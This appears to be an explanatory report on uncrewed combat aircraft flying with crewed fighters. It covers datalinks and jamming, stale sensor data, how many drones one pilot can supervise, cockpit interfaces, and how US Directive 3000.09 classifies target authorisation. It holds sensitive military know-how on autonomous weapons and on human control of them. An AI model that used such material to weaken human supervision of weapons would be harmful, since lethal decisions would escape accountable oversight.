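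F-35s exchange data over the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL). Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator* explains that the link uses frequencies of 12 to 18 gigahertz, which let a small antenna aim a narrow beam at the receiving aircraft, so an eavesdropper elsewhere picks up little. MADL grew out of an older link that connects F-22s to one another, according to Northrop Grumman staff interviewed in SLDinfo's *Crafting 21st Century Integrated Air-Enabled Combat Capability*.

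The two links are not compatible. In 2008 the Pentagon directed the Air Force and Navy to put MADL on the F-22, the F-35 and the B-2 bomber, as Paone reported. Yet the F-22 and F-35 still had separate links in December 2020, when they first shared data securely in both directions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer to "IoT.mil"* (2020). Janes described another test in which a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft translated data between one F-22 and five F-35s. A relay like this lets the jets exchange data despite their incompatible links, but it adds some delay and gives the enemy another aircraft to jam or shoot down.

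TWZ reported that the two aircraft in the F-22 trial of October 2025 needed no translation because their matching software-defined radios ran the same datalink, BANSHEE. A software-defined radio does in software much of what older radios did in fixed circuits, so engineers can change the link without replacing the hardware. This could make it easier for one CCA to work with several types of fighter.

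Satellites let aircraft communicate without a line of sight to each other. A signal takes a few milliseconds to travel up to a low-orbit satellite and back down, and about a quarter of a second by way of a geostationary satellite 36,000 kilometres up. Routing and processing add to both delays.

### The F-35 and MQ-20 satellite test

The F-35 test that General Atomics announced on 27 May 2026 used a satellite link of this kind. The F-35 stayed on the ground while the MQ-20 flew beyond line of sight. The pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to send commands for tactical manoeuvres and waypoint changes through low-orbit satellites. The MQ-20 returned tracks from ADS-B, the system that airliners and many other aircraft use to broadcast their positions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* lists location, altitude and velocity among the data that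 came back.

The test showed that orders and tracks could travel between a fighter's cockpit and a distant drone by satellite. This would be useful if the crewed lead aircraft were behind a mountain range or a thousand kilometres away. According to General Atomics' aircraft division (GA-ASI, 2026), the MQ-20 had also used a low-orbit satellite link, together with infrared sensing, in a large exercise on 24 February.

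The May test does not show how the link copes with jamming. General Atomics does not mention a jammer, a data rate or a delay in its statement. Inside Unmanned Systems says the link's architecture is designed to be more resilient in contested electromagnetic environments. There are reasons to think this design aim is realistic. An antenna that points at the sky can reject some of the noise from jammers on the ground, and with many satellites overhead, an aircraft that loses its link to one might switch to another. Ghashghai likewise suggested that many relays with multiple beams could make a network more robust, but called for further analysis. But an enemy could jam the satellites' receivers, or jam the aircraft from above.

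A parked F-35 also does not face some of the difficulties of combat, such as keeping contact with a satellite through hard turns and staying undetected. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the fighter later joined the drone in the air. A convincing test would have both aircraft flying under jamming, with published figures for how many orders arrived and how late they were.

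The use of ADS-B tracks also left untested whether the link could carry evidence to support an attack. A hostile fighter would be unlikely to broadcast its position, so a CCA would have to find it with its own sensors and send the pilot information about what they detected.

### An order and the evidence for it

As an illustration, suppose a link carries 50 kilobits per second, which is close to Link 16's middle rate. The pilot wants to see a one-megabyte image of a target before sending a 500-bit order to attack it:

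- Order: 500 bits ÷ 50,000 bits per second = 0.01 seconds
- Image: 8,000,000 bits ÷ 50,000 bits per second = 160 seconds

The order to attack would fit in a single Link 16 message, which can hold up to 560 bits. The image takes 16,000 times as long to send, and in those 160 seconds an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would cover 40 kilometres. A weak link can therefore carry the order, but it is too slow to send the evidence a pilot would want before giving it.

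These figures leave out waiting times and assume that nobody else is using the channel. The difference in time between sending the image and sending the order grows as more aircraft share the channel. If ten aircraft shared it equally, the image would take almost 27 minutes, while the order would still need only two slots.

The difficulty of sending pictures over a limited datalink is most serious for attacks on the ground, where a picture may be the best way to tell a missile launcher from a lorry. In air combat beyond visual range, the pilot usually has no picture to look at anyway. Much of the evidence there is small enough for even a weak link to carry, such as a track, a missing transponder reply or the type of radar an unknown aircraft is using.

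At 10 megabits per second, the image would arrive in under a second, and the pilot's limited attention would matter more than the link's speed. But sensors can fill even a link that fast. Ghashghai estimated that sending one large, detailed radar image every 30 seconds would take about 10 megabits per second. At 50 kilobits per second, one of those images would take more than an hour and a half to send.

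### Tracks, image crops and confidence scores

To fit the link, the CCA usually processes its sensor data on board and sends a summary. Tracks are a compact form of summary. At 500 bits each, 100 tracks would take one second to send over the link in the illustration. But a track omits the raw detections, so the pilot cannot tell whether the software has merged two aircraft into one or joined an airliner's path to a fighter's.

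According to Penney, F-22 and F-35 pilots normally rely on a combined picture from many sensors, but occasionally they need to look at the separate inputs and reject one that seems misleading. If a CCA sends only finished tracks, the pilot can reject a whole track but cannot find and remove the bad input.

A crop is a small part of an image that software has picked out because it might contain a target. The CCA sends only these crops for the pilot to judge. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, takes 1.6 seconds to send at 50 kilobits per second. In the radar images that Ghashghai considered, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres, so such a crop would show a square 30 metres across, which is large enough to include a vehicle but not an ambulance parked 50 metres from it. The pilot also never sees targets that the software misses. False alarms reduce the capacity saved, because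 the CCA has to send more crops.

Compression keeps the whole scene but loses detail. Reducing the one-megabyte image to an eighth of its size would cut the wait from 160 seconds to 20. Ghashghai decided against relying on compression because recognizing targets precisely required high-quality images.

A confidence score such as "hostile, 92 per cent" is even smaller, needing only a few bits, but it leaves out the reasons for the classification. The pilot does not know whether the remaining 8 per cent stands for another kind of military aircraft or for an airliner, which should greatly affect the decision. The score may also be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

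If two CCAs, One and Two, each report a score of 90 per cent, the pilot might take this as independent confirmation, but Two may have based its score on a track it received from One. The pilot could notice this only if the message named the sensor behind each score.

Combining the methods would help. The CCA could immediately send a track and a score, add a crop showing the main reason for its label, and hold the full image in case the pilot asks for it. This would take little capacity if the pilot asked for only one or two images, but the pilot would have to recognise which summaries needed checking. Pilots would be least likely to check the mistakes that the CCA reported with high confidence.

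### Three link states

What the aircraft can share depends on the link state, meaning who can still talk to whom:

- **Everyone connected:** the pilot and all the CCAs can exchange messages.
- **Lead cut off:** the CCAs can reach one another but not the pilot.
- **Every aircraft isolated:** no aircraft can reach any other.

The link between wingmen may survive when the link to the lead does not, mainly because the wingmen are closer to each other. Suppose CCAs One and Two are 10 kilometres apart and the F-22 is 100 kilometres behind them. If Two and the F-22 transmit with equal power and similar antennas, One receives Two's signal 100 times more strongly than the F-22's. The jammer puts the same noise into One's receiver in both cases, so it could drown out the pilot without drowning out Two. Short links also needed less protection in Ghashghai's calculations. Combined measures that weakened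 jamming by a factor of about 100,000 seemed adequate for links under 20 kilometres, while the design for robust longer links weakened it by a factor of about a billion.

The pilot may also cut the link on purpose to keep the F-22 hidden. Whether the CCAs can then keep exchanging messages depends partly on the network's design. Link 16 has no central station, so it keeps working when any one aircraft leaves. If the CCAs sent all their messages through the F-22, losing contact with it would also cut them off from each other.

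Short distances do not guarantee a connection. A strong jammer nearby could isolate every aircraft, or a mountain could block the link between wingmen One and Two while satellites still connected both to the pilot.

Aircraft have to infer the state of the link from missing messages. If the pilot goes quiet, the CCA cannot tell at first whether the cause is jamming, deliberate silence or the loss of the F-22. *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)* (Sorroche, 2005) describes a draft standard for simulating Link 16 that allows 60 seconds without a position report before a unit counts as having left the network. With a shorter limit, more ordinary gaps would count as lost contact, while a longer one would delay the CCA's preset response to losing contact.

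If the pilot orders an attack and receives no acknowledgement, either the order or the reply was lost, and the pilot can't tell whether the CCA has begun the attack. Sending the order again is safe only if the software can recognise a repeat and not treat it as an instruction to fire a second missile.

### How old information misleads

A reported position becomes less accurate as the target moves. According to Sorroche, Link 16 aircraft usually report their own positions every 12 seconds, but sometimes only every 24. If a CCA reported a hostile fighter's position at the same intervals, a fighter flying at 250 metres per second would move 3 kilometres between 12-second reports and 6 kilometres between 24-second reports. It would move 15 kilometres during a 60-second dropout.

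Software can correct for the gap between reports by moving the target's symbol forward along its last known course. This works well while the target flies straight, but a fighter in a hard turn, at about four times the force of gravity, can reverse direction in 20 seconds. If it began turning just after a report, the display would show it about 6 kilometres from its true position by the end of the turn, and heading in the opposite direction. The symbol would move smoothly the whole time, so the pilot would see no sign of the error.

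Delay can also make one aircraft look like two. If Two's report of a fighter is 12 seconds older than One's, the reported positions may be 3 kilometres apart, and software that ignores the age difference could display two fighters. The pilot might then fire a missile at each. To compare the reports properly, the software needs the time each sensor measured the target, because using the time the message arrived makes old data look new.

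A display could show the age of each track, or surround it with a circle that grows until the next report. For a target that might turn at any moment, a cautious circle would have a radius of 3 kilometres after 12 seconds and 15 kilometres after a minute, 25 times the area. Several circles would soon overlap and clutter the screen, but a single sharp symbol would make the target's position look more precise than it is.

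Orders can also become outdated before they arrive. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a missile launcher just before a dropout, and the link delivers the approval 40 seconds later. By then a bus may have stopped beside the launcher, and the pilot's reason for approving the attack would no longer hold. An expiry time would add only a few bits to the order and could let the CCA reject it if it arrived late. The pilot would have to choose that time by estimating how quickly the scene might change, perhaps from an image already several minutes old.

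## How many uncrewed aircraft a fighter pilot can manage

A faster datalink would bring more evidence into the cockpit, but the pilot would have no more time to look at it. Span of control is the number of uncrewed aircraft one person can manage at an acceptable standard. Researchers have tried to predict that number since the early 2000s, at first mostly for ground robots. Their simplest formula uses only two measurements.

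### The fan-out estimate

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich defined a robot's neglect time as how long it can go without human attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. One of their examples was a robot that accepts a compass direction, drives usefully until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot's performance back up to standard, including the time to work out what is wrong and enter a command.

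As an illustration, take a CCA that needs 15 seconds of instruction and can then fly alone for 120 seconds. It occupies the pilot for 15 seconds out of every 135, or a ninth of the time, so a pilot with nothing else to do could manage nine of them. Olsen and Goodrich called this number fan-out:

- Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1
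- 120 ÷ 15 + 1 = 9

The "plus one" is the aircraft the pilot is instructing while the other eight fly alone.

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer can't see which robot a person is thinking about. In *Fan-out*, a follow-up to the 2003 work, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person kept going, then used the equation to calculate the effort of interaction from these measurements. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect times to work out how many robots a person could handle with a given interface.

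Researchers still use fan-out estimates. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, relied partly on one to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. In preliminary trials, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. A manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds, including five seconds allowed for the person to understand the situation.

A fighter pilot can't give the CCAs full attention, because the pilot also has to fly, watch the radar and talk to other aircraft. If those tasks leave only a fifth of the pilot's time, the number of CCAs the pilot can manage falls from the nine in the illustration to 1.8, or one in practice.

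### Aircraft that have to wait

The fan-out formula also assumes that a person responds as soon as an aircraft needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an aircraft spends waiting. It may have to wait because the operator is busy with another aircraft, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting to the interaction time. If each instruction in the illustration comes after an average wait of 25 seconds, the estimate falls by more than half:

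- Fan-out with waiting = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1
- 120 ÷ (15 + 25) + 1 = 4

With a fifth of the pilot's attention, four becomes 0.8, so the pilot could not reliably keep even one CCA up to standard.

The correction is rather harsh, since a waiting aircraft takes none of the operator's time, and the operator may be doing something useful with another aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait because the aircraft performs badly throughout it, and they offer the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. However, a pilot who gave the CCAs only a fifth of their attention would probably take longer to notice problems, so the 25 seconds would increase and even 0.8 might be too high.

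Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people. Nine had some flying experience, but none had operated drones professionally. Each participant supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. One display showed times in a table, another showed them on a graphical timeline, and a third added the software's suggestions for avoiding busy periods. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

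Drones waited an average of 35 seconds behind another drone, but 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed a problem. Some participants forgot to order an attack and left a drone circling over its target, and others let one fly into a threat area. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these durations would not carry over to a real mission, but the difference between them is large. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting when participants had few plans to change, and 72 per cent when they had more.

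Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The reduction was still 36 per cent in the version that fired unless vetoed, which should have left people with the least to do. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. More importantly, much of the lost capacity came from problems nobody was working on, and a quicker way to enter commands would not fix that loss.

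### What the formula leaves out

A pilot has time to manage nine CCAs only if they need help one at a time. In combat, a single event often affects several at once. If four CCAs meet an unexpected missile battery together, and each needs 15 seconds of instruction, the last one waits 45 seconds. At 250 metres per second, it flies about 11 kilometres in that time. An average waiting time doesn't capture this, because a pilot might have no queue for 20 minutes and then a dangerously long one.

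People also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The pilot with nine CCAs would be busy all the time, and could manage at most six while staying under 70 per cent.

The number of aircraft a pilot can manage depends heavily on the standard of performance the pilot will accept. A pilot might accept an inefficient patrol route over empty sea but not poor flying close to a tanker. If a CCA could go ten minutes without help on patrol and 20 seconds beside the tanker, and each instruction took 15 seconds, the formula would give 41 aircraft for the patrol and two for the tanker. A designer could also raise the estimate without improving the aircraft. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that their simple robot would need attention less often if it drove more slowly.

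The formula does not account for errors. A pilot who sends One an order meant for Two has spent 15 seconds and now has two aircraft doing the wrong thing. If the mistake leads to a collision or an attack on the wrong target, the harm has little to do with the time needed to correct it.

The formula also treats aircraft as independent, but uncrewed wingmen usually work together, so moving One may leave a gap that Two has to fill. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a related problem, which is that interaction time grows with the number of robots because each extra robot gives the person more to remember. An order that takes 15 seconds with two CCAs may take longer with nine.

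In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson, Goodrich and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. They distinguished how long a robot can operate by itself from how long the person believes it can. If a CCA could fly alone for 120 seconds but its pilot checked it every 45, the estimated number of CCAs the pilot could manage would fall from nine to four. If the pilot instead trusted it for 200 seconds, it would perform below standard for the last 80. Better software would therefore increase span of control less than its designers might expect if pilots could not tell how good it was.

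### Operators with no aircraft to fly

Most experiments with large numbers of vehicles used people who could sit at a console and concentrate on the vehicles. Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets, while also doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. Participants with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with studies of air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

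A missile already on its way to a target is easy to supervise because it doesn't have to return home, refuel or stay in formation with a crewed aircraft. The experiment therefore suggests that even a dedicated operator would struggle with 16 CCAs, but it does not show that the operator could comfortably manage 12.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) found in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that an experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones. They then examined how to divide missions among several operators, which may be the more useful question for a force with many drones and too few people.

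Other work points to lower numbers. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, ground operators coped fairly well with three drones but found more than six difficult. They had to monitor each drone's condition, analyse sensor data and decide where to send it. The difficulty arose partly because any two drones could duplicate work or get in each other's way, and the number of pairs rises from three with three drones to 15 with six. Software that grouped the drones into teams helped because operators could manage a team's behaviour without directing every member.

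*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes software for offensive robot swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. It also explains the appeal of sending one command to a group. If a pilot takes 15 seconds to call a play that gives tasks to three CCAs, that is five seconds per aircraft, which would raise the simple estimate in the illustration from 9 to 25 aircraft. But the saving disappears as soon as one of the three needs separate attention.

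Group commands also leave the pilot with less control over each aircraft. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a dissertation based on three experiments, found that group commands were necessary for managing large numbers of machines but reduced people's ability to observe and direct individual ones.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's multi-vehicle systems also used people on the ground. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) reports that seven people took part in the initial evaluation of the laboratory's planner for defending a base. Another system, FLEX-IT, let a user move between manual control of a single vehicle and high-level commands based on the Playbook approach.

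### Pilots directing drones from a fighter simulator

In the fighter simulator at the Bundeswehr University Munich, German Air Force pilots have flown a jet and directed drones in the same mission. Gangl (2014) found this feasible with armed drones in the mission studied in *Kooperative Führung mehrerer unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge aus einem einsitzigen Kampfflugzeug*, a dissertation on directing several uncrewed aircraft from a single-seat fighter.

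In the early Munich designs, a pilot could assign a complex goal to the whole team, and up to five drones would negotiate who did which part. Heilemann and colleagues report that giving the drones this much freedom generally weakened the pilots' awareness and control and made them complacent. The drones needed less instruction, but the pilots were less able to notice when they should intervene. Cummings and Mitchell had found much the same weakness in people at a console.

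The group then had software aboard the crewed aircraft do the planning, and a pilot could use it to task one drone or a whole team. Heilemann and colleagues tested this with experienced German Air Force pilots. Tasking teams was faster and left less room for error than tasking drones individually, but the pilots sometimes needed to change a single drone's task. Schwerd and Schulte, describing work in the same simulator, report that pilots chose high levels of automation when time was short and lower-level control when they wanted to improve the software's plan. The pilots also trusted the drones very highly. That trust would help in a real CCA if the software were reliable enough to justify it, but a simulator with reliable drones is a poor place to learn when trust is misplaced.

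The tests were small but demanding. *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"*, from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, describes a campaign in which two fighter pilots took part in each of four weeks. After about a day and a half of instruction, each pilot flew five full missions, including support for ground troops and attacks on targets that had to be hit quickly. Fighter pilots are much harder to recruit than university students, but testing them on full missions is much more informative than having students click on symbols.

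The most recent Munich work is Dudek's (2025) dissertation on helping fighter pilots give tasks to drones, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*. It reports four simulator studies with German Air Force pilots. Dudek concluded that the assistance system was suitable for guiding several uncrewed aircraft.

All this is good evidence that a trained pilot can direct a handful of drones with a purpose-built cockpit. The Munich group typically worked with three to five uncrewed vehicles and one crewed aircraft. The studies are weaker evidence about the maximum, because they mainly compared ways of giving tasks and did not keep adding drones until the pilots failed. No published American study seems to have measured this limit for CCA pilots either.

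Simulators also make some of the work easier. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response*, pilots used a map and a timeline to give tasks to drones. The researchers arranged the targets and navigation points like the numbers on a clock so that the pilots didn't have to memorise their positions. This suited a study of where pilots look, but real targets won't be arranged so neatly. Ground simulators can't fully reproduce a hard turn or the fear of being shot down.

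### Three to eight CCAs per fighter

The proposed ratios of three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter overlap with the numbers in the Munich work only at the lower end. Eight is close to what dedicated operators have managed in experiments. Trevithick links the figure of three to exercises Kendall discussed and eight to Lockheed Martin's work on the F-35. It is still unclear how many CCAs the Air Force expects one person to direct.

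The ratio of CCAs to fighters can also differ from a pilot's span of control, the number of CCAs that pilot directs. If four fighters flew with twelve CCAs, the ratio would be three to one, but two pilots could direct six each and the other two none. A controller in another aircraft could direct some of the twelve. Planners can therefore buy eight CCAs per fighter without assuming that every pilot will manage eight, as long as they decide who will direct each one.

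Lieutenant General Cropsey warned about overload without saying how many aircraft would cause it, but he has little reason to exaggerate the problem because his own office oversees the programme. He compared what pilots need with a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works for sending an order but less well for deciding whether to send one, because someone using a phone can usually stop to think and a wrong tap is rarely fatal.

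Cropsey also wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulation before risking people in flight. To find out how many CCAs a pilot can manage, the Air Force could add simulated CCAs one at a time, under jamming and attack, until pilots start to miss threats to their own aircraft. It could then compare the limit measured for a particular cockpit and mission with the number of CCAs it plans to buy.

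### A test pilot's account

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, is often asked how many drones one person can fly. His answer in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), written in a personal capacity, ranges from one to hundreds, depending on the task. Someone landing a jet with a joystick can control one, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas could control hundreds. A fighter pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy might have time to give the CCAs only one input every five minutes.

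These are a test pilot's estimates, not measurements. If each aircraft needs 15 seconds of instruction, a person managing 100 patrols would need each CCA to work for almost 25 minutes without help. That seems plausible over a quiet stretch of sea. During the intercept, even a single CCA would have to last 285 seconds without help. If it could last only 120 seconds, as in the earlier illustration, it would be below standard for more than half of every five minutes.

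In five minutes, two fighters approaching each other at 300 metres per second each would close 180 kilometres, so one input might have to cover the entire approach in an intercept. The pilot could send an aim or call a play before the fight became too demanding, but would have little chance to correct it.

Search found the switch from flying an aircraft to supervising software, which took one keystroke, harder than dealing with errors at high speed in a cockpit. Search compares this supervision to handling a dog. Test pilots learn to stop when a machine does something unexpected, because in a conventional aircraft this usually means that something has broken. Software that finds its own solutions may instead have found a better one, so the pilot has to judge whether the machine is, in Search's words, "smart or broken".

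This difficulty appeared even in a very simple task. The first time the CCA programme's autonomy software flew one of the aircraft, it had to hold a height and speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. It turned inappropriately, and to reduce the risk of a collision, Search commanded a heading that the team had agreed beforehand. An expert on the software was on call during the test, but a pilot in combat would have nobody to ask and might have several CCAs to watch.

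In Search's other example, one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would change the route slightly, but the software might cut across the area to cover more ground. A pilot who saw only the turn could reasonably think the CCA had abandoned its patrol. Overriding the turn would undo a good decision and waste some of the pilot's time, but it would be dangerous not to intervene if the software had failed. Search notes that the same software that saves a pilot by distracting an opponent could cause a collision with a friendly aircraft.

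Judging a CCA's unexpected decisions adds to interaction time. If this added 30 seconds to each 15-second instruction, the simple estimate would fall from nine aircraft to fewer than four, before accounting for waiting time. Surprises may also lead the pilot to check the CCA more often than necessary, reflecting the gap between ability and trust that Perkins and colleagues measured. More inventive software could therefore reduce the number of aircraft a pilot can manage, even if it made better decisions on average.

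*Search* proposes a manual for commanding this kind of software on any aircraft. It would grade tasks by how hard they are for the software, because a change that seems trivial to a person, such as an oddly shaped patrol area, may be hard for a machine. Simulations would show how reliably the software did each task under different conditions. A task would also count as harder if it needed more commands than the pilot had the time and attention to give.

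This would let pilots make much of the judgement before the flight, when they have time for it. It could help them decide which tasks not to give a CCA during an intercept. It would help less with an individual surprise, because a pilot who knows that the software handles patrol boundaries correctly 95 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether a particular strange turn is an error. Search also warns that the figures could mislead if sensors worked less well in combat than in training, or if the latest software update contained a bug.

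### Tablets, voice, displays and a second crew member

Flight tests have mostly used tablets to control drones because tablets are quick to install. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who tried one in a jet, said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about another aircraft. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, told TWZ and other outlets in 2024 that a tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting but might not be the final answer. Both companies sell drone control systems, so their doubts about tablets deserve some weight.

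Penney recommends building CCA controls into the fighter's own displays and switches because a tablet makes pilots look away from the enemy. Pilots already use these displays and switches to send datalink commands to human wingmen, so they would have fewer new habits to learn. Penney compares the tablet to a gauge that engineers developing the Sidewinder wanted pilots to check to see whether the missile had detected its target. The test pilot Glenn Tierney objected that pilots would have to look away from the enemy, so the engineers used a sound instead.

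Voice control would let pilots keep their eyes outside and their hands on the controls, but they also need their voices for the radio, and long orders take time to speak. Dudek compared voice commands with touchscreen buttons, touchscreen gestures, and a combination of looking at an object and pressing a button. The best method depended strongly on the situation, so Dudek recommended offering pilots a choice. A pilot could then speak a short order during a turn and use the touchscreen for a complicated one in level flight.

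The earlier illustration uses invented numbers to show roughly how much each improvement might help. Its last column assumes the pilot can spare a fifth of their attention.

| Change | Seconds alone | Seconds of instruction | Seconds of waiting | Fan-out | With a fifth of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 15 | 25 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Faster orders, perhaps by voice | 120 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
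| Display that reveals problems sooner | 120 | 15 | 10 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Software that needs help half as often | 240 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 1.4 |
| All three | 240 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 3.4 |

Cutting the instruction time by two-thirds adds only one aircraft, because the CCA still spends most of the delay waiting for the pilot to notice it. The pilot can manage three CCAs, the lowest proposed ratio, only with all three improvements. Different numbers would change these totals, but shortening the instructions would still help little wherever CCAs waited much longer for the pilot's attention than the instructions took.

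Better displays look more promising, although they can also add work. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, participants using the display that highlighted future busy periods and suggested solutions became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate attention. A CCA display should probably interrupt the pilot only for problems that need a decision soon.

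Dudek tested software that flags problems with a pilot's order and suggests an alternative. For example, it could warn a pilot who had given a CCA an unsuitable task. This approach could help pilots notice the system's mistakes, but it took longer than having the software propose a task first. Neither is always better. The extra seconds would be easier to justify for an attack than for a change of patrol route.

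Adding a second crew member would increase the number of CCAs a crew could manage more than any of these displays. Penney writes that the designers of the F-4, a 1960s fighter, worried that one person couldn't fly it, run its radar and fire its missiles, so they added a second cockpit. Better displays and computers later let the Air Force return to a single pilot in the F-15. One pilot could eventually be enough to manage CCAs too, but the first generation may need a second person. In the illustration, someone in the back seat who gave the CCAs four-fifths of their attention could manage three without any other improvement.

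The F-22 and F-35 have only one seat, but the Air Force is also considering the F-15E and F-15EX, which have two. An operator aboard a tanker or on the ground could also take over some of the work, and Search predicts that people will command CCAs from both. These operators would have more time for each aircraft than a fighter pilot would, but they would usually be much farther from it, and an enemy could more easily jam the longer link.

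## What counts as choosing a target

A fighter pilot who can send the uncrewed wingmen only one input every few minutes has to authorise several shots with each input. The pilot might name the aircraft to attack, or describe them and let software find them. Both authorise the attack, but the second also leaves the software to determine which aircraft fit the description.

### Four kinds of authorisation

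Suppose again that an F-22 leads two CCAs towards four hostile aircraft, which appear on the pilot's display as tracks 7 to 10. The pilot could authorise an attack in any of these ways:

| Authorisation | Example | What the pilot knows | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identified target | "Attack track 7." | Which object to attack, and the evidence that it is hostile | The approach, the moment to fire, and whether the object it is following is still track 7 |
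| Approved target group | "Attack tracks 7 to 10." | Every member of the group | The same for each track, plus the order of attack and which CCA attacks which |
| A type within an area and time | "Until 14:40, attack any Su-35 inside this box." | The description, the area and the time limit | Which objects fit the description |
| A mission aim | "Keep hostile aircraft away from the tanker." | The result wanted | What counts as a threat, and whether to attack it at all |

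A pilot who chooses a single target or a group judges objects that sensors have already found, but a pilot who chooses a type has to predict what will match a description. The Su-35 order is sound only if the software can tell a Su-35 from everything else that might enter the box before 14:40, including aircraft that were still on the ground when the pilot gave the order. Identifying the type also doesn't establish nationality, since both Russia and China fly the Su-35.

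If the pilot is wrong about track 7, the CCAs attack one wrong aircraft, but if the software confuses another aircraft's radar with the Su-35's, it may repeat the error with every aircraft that carries that radar until the order expires.

A mission aim requires the software to predict what other aircraft will do. A fighter heading towards the tanker might be attacking it or passing by. The CCA could shoot, jam the fighter's radar or fly between the two aircraft, and the pilot might learn of an attack only when the missile launches. If the pilot adds "ask me before firing", the software instead proposes each target it finds, and the pilot accepts or rejects it.

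### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The US military's rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline for the update fell on 3 September.

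No revised text appears to be public. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, were still describing the existing review process on 23 September. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, but outsiders might not see that notice. The 2023 text is therefore the latest one available, and it has three relevant definitions:

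- **Semi-autonomous weapon system:** once activated, its intended use is to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- **Autonomous weapon system:** "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system:** an autonomous system whose design lets operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

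The operator has to be a person. The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the same text defines an operator as a person. If planning software aboard the F-22 selected targets for the pilot, the CCA would therefore not count as semi-autonomous.

A CCA that attacks only track 7, or only tracks 7 to 10, is semi-autonomous. The directive lets such a system find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and choose when to fire. After approving the four tracks, the pilot could let the CCAs decide which to attack first and when to fire, without sending another message. The definition does not cover the choice of which aircraft fires, but that choice seems to give the CCAs less control over targets than ranking them does.

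The order to attack any Su-35 makes the CCA autonomous under the directive, because a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", does not count as a specific target group. A smaller box or shorter time limit does not change this. If the pilot can watch and stop the attacks, the CCA is operator-supervised but still autonomous. A mission aim also makes the CCA autonomous if it may fire at anything it classifies as a threat. With "ask me before firing", the CCA is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selects each target by approving it.

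An aircraft can seem to be both autonomous and semi-autonomous, because the first definition depends on whether it *can* select targets and the second on whether its users *intend* it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly count as autonomous, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If a CCA has an additional mode in which its users intend it to choose targets for itself, the rules for autonomous weapons apply, even if pilots rarely use that mode.

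### What the autonomous label requires

US policy allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before operational use. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out each review. The deputy secretary can waive a review for urgent military need, and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

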